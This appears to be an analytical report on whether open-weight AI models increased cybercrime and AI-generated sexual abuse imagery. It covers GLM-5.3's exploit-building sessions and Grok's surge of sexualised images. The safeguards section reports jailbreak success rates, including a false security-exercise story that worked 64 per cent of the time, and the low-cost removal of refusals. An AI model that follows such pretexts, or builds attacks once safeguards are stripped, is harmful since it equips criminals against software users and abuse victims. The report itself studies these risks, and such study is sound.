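The team's working sessions with the model are more striking than the scores. One researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a copy of a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. The run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

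CAISI, the US government's testing centre, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet, but placed it about four months behind the best US models. In its tests, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 100 per cent for the best US model, and 9.4 per cent on ExploitGym, compared with 44.4 per cent. These results look much worse for GLM-5.3 than Anthropic's, partly because CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial success, whereas Anthropic counted complete attacks. They also compared GLM-5.3 with different models. CAISI and Anthropic still largely agree, because Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, an August model, equalled one from April, which also puts it about four months behind.

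Extra time also helped GLM-5.3 less than it helped the strongest closed model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that, in Z.ai's results from a timed test of attack development, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247.

It is less clear that GLM-5.3 was better than GLM-5.2 at finding flaws. Z.ai reported that it narrowly beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of that skill. But Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* gives it a lower score than GLM-5.2 (23.8 against 26.8 per cent) on a measure that combines how many real flaws a model finds with how many of its reports are correct. Pogorelec reports that when researchers at the security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3's memory of the original code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful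 runs they examined. The model may do worse on private software it has never seen.

If GLM-5.3 changed cybercrime, the change should appear first in attacks that exploit published flaws. GLM-5.2 was about as good as GLM-5.3 at many other criminal tasks, so those should have changed less.

### How its safeguards held up

Fasano and colleagues, who carried out Anthropic's analysis, tried three ways of getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated tests, 50 times each. A false story about a security exercise worked 64 per cent of the time. The other two approaches, which required more control over the model than Claude's customers have, worked 92 and 100 per cent of the time. The attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on.

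The team also made its own uncensored version, which refused between 2 and 12 per cent of clearly harmful requests, compared with more than 90 per cent before the change. It did as well as the original on science questions, which suggests that the alteration did little general damage, though such questions are a poor test of hacking skill. The work cost about $4,400, and the team estimated that experienced people could do it for $1,200. Few criminals would need to spend even that, because others had already posted altered copies.

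Some attackers wouldn't need an altered copy, because the official version refused none of the tasks in Irregular's simulated attacks. Its training seems to have taught it to refuse openly harmful requests but not technical ones, and a competent attacker can usually keep to technical requests.

Anthropic described the model as released without meaningful safeguards. That is harsh, since Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights to strengthen the safeguards, but outsiders removed the protection added in those two weeks almost immediately. Anthropic also sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, whose prices are much lower. Vonk points out that Anthropic's report ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors, which could be both sincere and commercially convenient. CAISI's assessment supports the finding about capability. The success rates against the safeguards come from Anthropic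 alone, though Irregular's experience is consistent with them.

GLM-5.3 needs data-centre equipment, which most attackers would have to rent, but by October companies were selling access to uncensored models through ordinary online services. *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), a podcast with Florian Brand, links to two of them.

### What people expected

Lambert later collected predictions from April about what would happen if a model like Mythos Preview became widely available. Anthropic wrote that the fallout "could be severe". The podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) made a more specific forecast on April 28 that attackers would probably exploit more flaws that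 were known but not yet repaired over the following months.

On August 17, three days after Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman linked to the launch page and warned that open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the frontier would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI has a commercial interest similar to Anthropic's, although it has published open-weight models of its own.

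Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and cybersecurity, had argued the opposite on July 1 in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He says defenders stand to gain more from these models than attackers do, because defenders are far more numerous, have more computing power, control the software under attack and can check it before release. He argues that skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so a better model adds little to what they can achieve. Saxe also points to fraud and impersonation, where capable AI had been available for years without transforming what criminals did.

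An incident that summer supports part of this argument. Hugging Face needed help investigating a break-in that involved OpenAI's models, but leading US models refused because of their safeguards, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Safeguards that cannot distinguish an investigator from an intruder hinder defence, and a count of prevented attacks would not include that harm.

Saxe wrote that attackers could make open-weight models more useful than closed ones by removing their safeguards and training them further, and that few attackers would rely heavily on a service that monitored them. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he described how a private model at GLM-5.2's level could let criminals supervise teams of hacking agents through each stage of a break-in. His two essays are compatible if open-weight models mainly help moderately skilled criminals. They also suggest that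 a rise in competent attacks by people who previously could not manage them would be stronger evidence of an effect than another success by an elite state group.

A disaster on the scale Wiblin described would be obvious within days, so a month without one is strong evidence against the idea that one would immediately follow the release. Brockman gave neither a size nor a date for the acceleration he warned of, so almost any increase in attacks would fit. An increase in published flaws wouldn't show whether Brockman or Saxe is right, because both would expect more people to find flaws. They disagree about who benefits, which depends on how many successful break-ins follow.

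### The quiet month

On October 6, about 39 days after the weights appeared, Nathan Lambert published "The cyber risk discourse is broken". Lambert is an AI researcher who had argued since April against alarm over open-weight models. According to 4o4-ai's summary of his earlier essay, he objected that the weights alone would not reproduce a model's real-world effectiveness, because users also needed computing power and tools.

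His October post said there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also argued that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more incidents in that case, but saw them as an acceleration of existing risks. The next day, *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reported that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model.

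Victims often take weeks to discover a break-in and longer to report it, so Lambert could have seen only part of what had happened. If half of all break-ins become public within 90 days, and the rest continue to emerge at the same proportional rate, only about 14 per cent of those committed in the first 39 days would have been public on October 6. By December 5, only 30 per cent of all break-ins since the release would be public. Criminals also need time to learn a new model. The quiet month was therefore good evidence that the release had not caused immediate chaos, but very weak evidence against a moderate rise in crime.

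### Black October

Two weeks after Lambert's post, there was a burst of alarming news about software security, which people began calling "Black October". Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), a French summary that AI agents wrote from an English newsletter, dates most of the news to October 21 and 22.

The most prominent disclosure was PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws that let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. The flaws were in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites. News of them leaked before fixes were ready, and The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that PHP's developers scheduled emergency fixes. GitLab, whose software many companies use to store their code, fixed a flaw rated 10 out of 10 for severity. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE Across 12 Years* (2026) reports that it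 affected versions going back to 2014.

*Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) adds several more events from the same week, including one in which someone posted Linux vulnerabilities in the wrong group chat. Such lists mix researchers' discoveries of flaws, criminals' attempts to use them, and successful break-ins.

| Event | What it was | Link to an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell | Disclosed flaws | Not established |
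| GitLab | Disclosed flaw, then an attempted attack | Not established |
| Node.js, NGINX and HTTP/3 | Disclosed flaws | Not established |
| eMudhra, an Indian company that certifies websites' identities | Disclosed weakness in its keys | Claude, according to the researcher who broke them |
| LiteLLM, software for connecting programs to AI models | Attack that put a password stealer in an official release | Not established |
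| Zeabur, a hosting company | Break-in affecting 321,810 accounts | Not established |
| Quest Diagnostics, a US medical laboratory company | Exposure of patient data | Not established |
| ConnectWise, a maker of IT management software | Break-in by a group aligned with China | An open agent program; the model behind it is not established |
| Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange | Suspected theft of billions | Not established |

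No attack in the table has an established link to GLM-5.3. The only clear link to a named model is in the eMudhra discovery, where a researcher reported that Claude had broken the company's keys in a single request. One of the keys was the number 4, so the episode is better evidence of eMudhra's carelessness than of Claude's ability.

The ConnectWise case comes closest to what Brockman had warned about. Microsoft blamed a group it calls Storm-0940, which used an open-source agent program named ARTEX to attack Microsoft 365 accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. The program made about 2,900 login attempts a minute, and in some cases the group gained privileged access in under three hours. But although ARTEX is open source, it directs a separate model, which may have been open or closed. Mass login attempts also require little of the skill that distinguished GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2.

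The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) reports that the Alpine Linux project rebuilt its server after someone tried to exploit the GitLab flaw. The project then found that updating GitLab had not been enough, because a vulnerable version of another component, Ruby, was still in place. PHP2Shell had potential victims all over the internet, but the notes to Lambert's October 25 podcast quote the security analyst John Hultquist saying it "hasn't caused a disaster yet".

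Fast exploitation also predated the release. On August 20, about a week before GLM-5.3's weights were available, *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) described attacks on a different GitLab flaw. On September 11, after the release, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) described another case. A reader who saw only the September report might have attributed the speed to GLM-5.3. In the week Z.ai introduced the model, researchers at the security firm Dream had also found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

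### Was Lambert wrong?

In an October 30 post, Lambert asked whether he had been wrong. He largely stood by his earlier view but admitted he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" was perhaps not the right word for an expensive and disruptive period in which the whole industry would have to change how it maintains software. He also gave more credit to people who had predicted instability but not catastrophe.

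Lambert used the attack on Firefox that researchers at Epoch AI had built with GLM-5.3 to explain why disclosures had not led directly to disasters. Their web page could steal files from a visitor's computer, but after finding the flaw, a criminal would still have to put such a page online and get people to visit it. Lambert thought the chaos had so far been confined to people who run large digital services.

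His revised position is reasonable, but the October news should not have changed anyone's mind much about open-weight models in particular. Most of the events in the table were discoveries of flaws or had no known connection to AI, so they are better evidence that many people were suddenly finding flaws than that criminals had gained an advantage. They also don't vindicate his earlier post. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) explains that attackers can keep building attacks on a published flaw until every owner has installed the repair. If GLM-5.3 made this work easier, some of the harm from October's disclosures would arrive in November or later.

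### Why the dates alone prove little

Epoch AI found that the count of published flaws was already climbing in the spring, when defenders had Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 did not yet exist. Z.ai then added to the total. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company said, before publishing the weights, that it had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Anyone using a graph of disclosures to measure the threat would be counting all this defensive work as part of it.

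Even a count of the flaws that attackers exploit can mislead. If attackers exploit 2 per cent of published flaws, and defenders triple the number they publish, attackers will exploit three times as many without becoming more capable. Researchers would do better to track the share of flaws that attackers exploit, how soon they do so, and how much damage follows.

Existing trends cause a similar problem for counts of break-ins. If serious break-ins rose from 100 in the month just before the release to 150 in the third month after it, that would look like a 50 per cent increase. But if break-ins were already growing by 10 per cent a month, researchers should have expected 133, and the unexplained increase is only 13 per cent. If the earlier growth was really 15 per cent a month, they should have expected 152, so the existing trend would account for the whole increase. A few months of noisy data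 could not establish which growth rate was right.

Closed models also improved throughout the period. By the time Lambert and Brand recorded their podcast, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic had released its Claude 5.5 models. A rise in attacks during October could have come from criminals who bypassed those models' safeguards. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released in early November, so any later effect of GLM-5.3 would be mixed with the effect of another open-weight model.

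Fable 5 is a better closed model to compare with GLM-5.3 than Mythos Preview, which few criminals could use. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5 with cybersecurity safeguards, and it was available before GLM-5.3's weights were. Mythos 5 is better than GLM-5.3 at building attacks, so it would be evidence for the safeguards if attacks had stayed level while the public had Fable 5 and then risen after the weights came out.

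The release of GLM-5.3 has no control group, because everyone connected to the internet became exposed to the model's users at the same moment. By contrast, John Snow could compare customers of two water companies in the same cholera epidemic.

### A more informative test

Researchers could compare kinds of attack instead of populations. GLM-5.3 improved most at turning known flaws into working attacks, so those attacks should have increased more than break-ins with stolen passwords, for which earlier models were already adequate. If both kinds rose by 40 per cent, the more likely explanation would be that crime had grown generally. If attacks on known flaws rose by 60 per cent and password break-ins by 20 per cent, the difference of 40 percentage points would be a first estimate of the new ability's effect. This comparison would still not separate the effect of GLM-5.3 from that of new closed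 models, which also improved at building attacks, unless researchers could tell from logs or seized equipment which models the attackers had used.

The two weeks between Z.ai's launch of GLM-5.3 and the publication of its weights offer another comparison. People could use the model with service-side safeguards during those weeks and without them afterwards. The model was the same, so this comparison avoids the differences in capability that confound most others. Two weeks is too short for most crimes to develop, let alone become public. But Moonshot also offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service for about two weeks before the weights were due, and Brand says developers increasingly do this. Researchers could combine many such releases, and because the dates would differ, an unrelated event would be less likely to explain the result.

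Decoy servers would suit these short periods. Researchers could keep machines with the same known flaws online throughout the year and record how soon and how skilfully attackers exploit each flaw. The results would not depend on victims noticing or reporting attacks, and the number of exposed flaws would stay constant while the number of published ones grew. Experienced attackers might recognise and avoid the decoys, so the results would mainly reflect automated attacks and less careful criminals. Saxe's argument suggests that a better model would help these attackers most.

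The companies that investigate real break-ins have the most useful records of them. They know when an intruder entered, which can be months before the public announcement, and sometimes recover the attacker's files. A shared dataset would need the date of entry, the method, the attacker's apparent skill and any evidence that the attacker used a model. It should also record the cases where investigators looked for such evidence and found none. Companies that host open-weight models could add monthly usage figures for GLM-5.3, because the model could hardly have caused an increase in attacks that came before many people were using it.

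The more incidents there are, the smaller the effect such data could reveal. Suppose serious break-ins average 100 a month with no underlying trend, and GLM-5.3 raises that number by 10 per cent. Researchers would need about 17 months of data on each side of the release to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. By then several stronger open-weight models would be available. With 1,000 incidents a month, they would need only about two months on each side, so the test works much better for common break-ins than for serious ones.

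Researchers would also have to wait for the incidents to become public. If half become public within 90 days, as assumed earlier, a study of the six months after the release would capture about 86 per cent of cases if it waited another six months before counting. The first reasonably complete count would therefore come at the end of August 2027. Researchers could make the study more convincing by publishing numerical predictions now, so that neither side could later claim to have expected whatever happened.

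## Sexual abuse imagery made with open and closed image generators

People have used AI image generators to make sexual pictures of children, and of adults who never consented, often enough that the cases can be counted. Open-weight generators became capable of this early, one person can make the pictures at home, and the pictures often end up where others can find them. Models with and without safeguards should therefore be easier to compare here than in hacking or terrorism, where investigators have identified the model in only a few dozen cases.

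### Stable Diffusion and its closed rivals

Stability AI, a London company, published Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures, on August 22, 2022. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) describes it as similar to OpenAI's earlier, closed DALL-E 2, but without the filters that stopped that system from depicting public figures or producing very offensive content. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, stressed that Stability AI, unlike OpenAI, had released the whole model, so anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run it at home.

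The two models were similar in ability, and the closed one came first. If safeguards reduce misuse, abuse should have followed the release of the open model but not the closed one, and that is roughly what happened. *Child sex abuse images generated by AI risk flooding the internet* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) reports that some users quickly learned to make pornography with Stable Diffusion, often of real people without their consent. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse imagery, began receiving reports of AI-made material in early 2023. Its technology chief, Dan Sexton, said closed services such as DALL-E appeared to have been better at blocking misuse. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) calls the arrival of open image models a "significant step-change".

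The timing is good evidence but not conclusive. When Stable Diffusion was released, DALL-E 2 had been out for only about four months, and OpenAI was still limiting who could use it. The IWF also started monitoring AI only in early 2023, so it has no count from before the release.

Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 to guard against child abuse imagery, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Some users called this censorship and planned their own unrestricted models. TechInformed's *Internet set to become awash with AI generated child abuse images* reports that the IWF later saw dark-web users complain that the latest version made sexual content harder to produce.

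But David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory told O'Brien and Hadero that people making explicit content involving children overwhelmingly chose older versions, which were still easy to get. Filtering the data seems to have made the new version less useful to offenders without depriving them of much, because they could use the previous version instead. In the substitution formula, e was close to 1. Filtering the first version's data would probably have achieved more.

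Some people had other reasons to keep the old version. Stability AI had also replaced the component that connects words with pictures, and users found that the new version no longer imitated their favourite artists.

### Counting the images

One of the two ways the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) has counted AI-made images is by studying a single dark-web forum for a month. The Decoder's *Experts report alarming rise in AI generated child pornography content* puts the number of AI images on the forum in September 2023 at 20,254, of which analysts assessed 11,108. The IWF's *‘Worst nightmares’ come true* (2023) reports that they confirmed 2,978 as criminal under UK law. When analysts returned in the spring of 2024, they assessed more than 12,000 new images and found over 3,500 criminal ones, according to the IWF's *AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse a ‘stark vision of the future’* (2024).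 The criminal share of the assessed images barely changed, from 27 to about 29 per cent.

The second way is to count what analysts find in a year, from public reports and their own searches. The table covers only imagery realistic enough for UK law to treat it like photographs. The figures for 2023 and 2024 are from the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, and those for 2025 are from its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* and *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The latest figure is from *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026), by the news service bdnews24.com.

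| Period | Reports containing AI imagery | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 42 | – | – |
| 2024 | 193 | About 7,050 | 13 |
| 2025 | 491 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | – | 6,310 | – |

The trend between 2024 and 2025 depends on what is counted. Reports rose by 154 per cent, but images and videos together rose by only 14 per cent, because the average report contained fewer of them. Videos rose from almost none to thousands, while still images fell by about 35 per cent.

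That fall makes the increase in 2026 look larger. The IWF found about 40 per cent more images in six months than in the whole of 2025, so the monthly rate was about 2.8 times that of 2025, but only about 1.8 times that of 2024. The sources differ slightly on the 2025 total. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives 4,512, which would account for the 40 per cent. The IWF's own annual figure of 4,586 makes the increase 38 per cent.

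None of these figures measures how many images offenders make. The IWF says its totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports, and it cannot see files on private devices or in encrypted messages. It also said that, for its 2024 count, analysts recorded an image as AI-made only if its source or embedded data suggested it was. As generators improve, more of their output can pass for photographs, so the undercount may be growing.

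Helpline calls also point to growth. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) quotes the head of Stop It Now, a helpline for people worried about their own behaviour, as saying that the number of callers who described using AI to view or make such images had doubled in a year. Of those who had accessed AI images, 91 per cent had also seen non-AI images of real children. So for most of these callers, AI added to other offending, though people who ring a helpline may not be typical.

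AI images made up about 1 per cent of the 449,298 child sexual abuse images that the IWF recorded in 2025, but even a small share can do considerable additional harm. Some AI images depict victims of past abuse in new scenes, and others are sexual images made from innocent photographs of children.

### Which tools offenders choose

The counts don't show which generator made each image, so the best source on that is what offenders tell one another. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026), open-source systems "remain the tool of choice" for people making this material because they run privately and accept any request. Analysts found 202 models altered for this purpose on one dark-web forum in December 2025, including some designed to depict known victims.

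This is the judgement of experienced analysts rather than a count of images by tool. It avoids the bias that providers' logs introduce into records of cybercrime, because the IWF starts from forums and images. But members of dark-web forums care more than most people about anonymity, and are especially likely to run a model at home. Others use whatever apps are on their phones. O'Brien and Hadero mention a Spanish police investigation into teenagers who allegedly used an app to make their schoolmates appear nude.

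A child targeted with such an app may report the image directly. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* describes 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from British children who believed someone had faked a sexual image of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

Offenders might avoid closed services because these services refuse their requests or can identify them. The IWF has seen forums advise members against using cloud-based models such as Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator, and some forums ban people who try, for fear that the provider will keep data that could identify them. Grok's restrictions on sexual images were notoriously weak, so refusals alone can't explain why these forums avoided it. The prospect of being traced seems to be a strong deterrent in its own right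 for this group. The bans also suggest that at least a few members had used such services.

Monitoring drove these offenders away from closed services but didn't stop them from offending. They already had open-weight models good enough for their purpose, although the IWF cites an estimate that such models lag several months behind commercial ones.

Misuse of video generators also rose after open models became available. The IWF reports that several open-source video models came out in 2025 and immediately became popular with offenders. The Japan Times reports 1,286 AI videos in the first half of that year, compared with two in the same period of 2024. Another 2,157 followed in the second half. The IWF says only that the new models may have contributed to the rise. Analysts believe some offenders moved from still images to video, which would help explain why the number of images fell, but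 the IWF doesn't record who switched.

### Models made to depict real people

Most people who want a sexual image of a particular person don't have to alter a model themselves, because someone else may have published one. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, examined the metadata (descriptive records) of thousands of altered image models on the model-sharing sites Hugging Face and Civitai. *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), by the same researchers, reports that one popular site had nearly 35,000 models for depicting identifiable people, and describes such models as intended for making sexualised images of women without their consent.

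Like the counts of uncensored text models, the study measures supply rather than use. But it supports Kapoor and colleagues' judgement that open-weight models add considerably to this kind of abuse.

Hawkins and colleagues announced their findings in May 2025. Later that month, Civitai banned models that depict real people, after pressure from its payment processors. The ban mainly affected people who had not already downloaded the models they wanted. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* reports that it is now illegal in Britain to adapt or distribute a model designed to make child sexual abuse material.

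### A closed service with weak safeguards

Grok, xAI's chatbot, shows what can happen when a closed service has weak safeguards. Users of X, the social network xAI owns, can ask Grok's account there to alter a photograph, and it posts the result publicly. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates the launch of a feature for editing real photos to December 29, 2025. Two days later, Elon Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Users were soon asking Grok to undress women and children in other people's photos.

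For the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted the images Grok posted, using data from a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31 to January 8. Two AI models examined 525,000 of the images, and people checked a selection of the results. The Times estimated that at least 41 per cent of all the posts contained sexualised images of women.

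The Center for Countering Digital Hate classed 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised and applied that share to a total of 4.6 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) gives a third estimate, from the researcher Genevieve Oh, who followed Grok's account for 24 hours.

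| Estimate | Period | Sexualised images | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 9 days | At least 1.8 million, of women only | 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days | 3.0 million, of women, men and children | 11,400 |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours | About 160,000 | 6,700 |

The estimates differ by less than a factor of two, which is close given how differently the researchers worked. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the Center counted any photorealistic person in underwear or swimwear, so its total could include pictures of willing or imaginary people. The Center campaigns against online abuse, and Musk sued it in 2023, but the Times separately reached an estimate of similar magnitude.

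The Center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. With sampling error alone, the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The estimate is several times the number of AI images that the IWF confirmed in 2025, but the two figures are not comparable because the IWF counts only images that meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse.

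X limited image generation to paying users on January 8, according to Conger and colleagues, or January 9, according to Newswav. On January 14, it added restrictions on editing real people into revealing clothing. Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither restriction applied to Grok's separate app and website, where users could keep making sexual images in private.

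### Comparing a service with itself

When a service tightens its safeguards, researchers can compare the images it makes afterward with those it made a few days earlier. The model is the same, so differences in ability don't distort the result. Most of the users are the same too, which reduces self-selection, and the service posts the images itself, so researchers know which generator made them.

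The published Grok figures don't provide such a test. The fourteenfold rise compares the days before and after Musk's posts, not weak safeguards with strong ones. It reflects both a new feature and heavy publicity, and the "before" period includes two days when the editing feature was already available. The fall after January 8 would be the test of safeguards. Conger and colleagues report that the first restriction significantly reduced the number of images, but don't give a figure.

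Even an exact figure would need correcting, because a craze fades by itself. Suppose Grok made 200,000 sexualised images a day before a restriction and 20,000 a day a week later, a fall of 90 per cent. If interest would have halved anyway, Grok would have made 100,000 a day without the restriction, so the restriction prevented 80 per cent of those images. If users also made an extra 30,000 a day in the private app, the restriction prevented only half.

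Ordinary edits, such as changing a photo's background, could help show how quickly interest faded. They would work as a comparison for the January 14 restrictions, which didn't affect them, but not for the January 8 restrictions, which blocked all image requests from people who didn't pay. The January 8 change also altered who used the service. People who stopped may have objected to the price or not wanted to attach payment details to such a request.

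By then, several governments had begun investigations, and fear of prosecution may have discouraged some users regardless of what the software allowed. Others may have switched to different tools. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem of AI-made sexual images on X extends well beyond Grok, and that X blocked his organisation's research into it. Without independent access to X's data, it would be hard to tell whether abuse had really fallen or users had moved to other generators.

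The harm might also fall even if every user switched from Grok to a private app. Grok posted its pictures publicly on a large social network, which could humiliate the victim at once. Someone using the app had to decide separately whether to publish the image.

The surge is evidence about whether people blocked by safeguards switch to unguarded models. Free image generators with no effective safeguards had already been available for more than three years, along with websites for making fake nudes. Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok posted more than 40 times as many sexualised images of women in nine days. The comparison is loose because a video takes more work than a picture, but most of Grok's users had evidently not been making such images at nearly this rate. This suggests that safeguards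 on other popular services had been stopping many casual users, and that few of them had gone looking for an unguarded model.

The surge is hard to reconcile with the view that safeguards on closed services are pointless once an open-weight alternative exists. Novelty and the audience may have created some of the demand, so we can't assume that millions of people had been waiting for a tool like this. By contrast, the forum members whom the IWF observes find unguarded models, share them and avoid services that could identify them.

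### How far the image evidence carries over

Image abuse differs from hacking and weapons in ways that affect how much a missing safeguard matters.

| | Sexual images | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill needed besides the model | Very little | Some, especially when the model makes mistakes | A great deal |
| Physical obstacles | None beyond a computer | Few | Materials, equipment, production and delivery |
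| Willing offenders | Many | Many, but most have ready-made tools | Very few |
| Visibility | Others can often find and count the images | Victims may take months to notice | A successful attack would be obvious, but preparations may not be |

Far more people are willing to commit online child sexual abuse than terrorism. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) quotes a British National Crime Agency official as saying police arrest nearly 1,000 people a month over online child sexual abuse. That is about 12,000 arrests a year in one country, though most may not involve AI. Tech Against Terrorism's tracker has only a few dozen cases worldwide.

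With so many offenders and so few obstacles, the effect of an unguarded image model appears quickly in the counts. The same relative effect on weapons could go unseen for decades. Suppose an unguarded model raises a person's chance of getting past the knowledge stage of a crime from 10 to 90 per cent. If 10,000 people a year want to make abusive images and face no other obstacle, the number who succeed rises from 1,000 to 9,000. If ten people a year attempt a weapon, and only 1 per cent of those who get the knowledge complete the remaining steps, the expected number of attacks also rises ninefold, but only from 0.01 to 0.09 a year, or from one every 100 years to one every 11.

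Safeguards also work better when a request's purpose is obvious. A request to undress someone in a photograph is easy to recognise, and a filter can also check the finished picture. Criminals' programming requests often look innocent, which may be why Claude became popular on cybercrime forums while some child abuse forums were banning cloud-based image generators. Evidence from image abuse would therefore probably overstate how much refusals can reduce hacking. Weapons fall in between, since some requests are clearly meant to kill and others look like ordinary laboratory work.

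The casual users who flocked to Grok are also a poor guide to people planning mass murder, who would presumably put more effort into finding another model. Members of the dark-web forums are a closer match in that respect, and they seem to have readily switched to open-weight models. But they can see immediately whether a substitute model has produced the picture they wanted, whereas someone who asks a weaker model how to make a weapon may not learn that the answer is wrong until the attempt fails. A mistake with toxic or explosive materials could also kill them.
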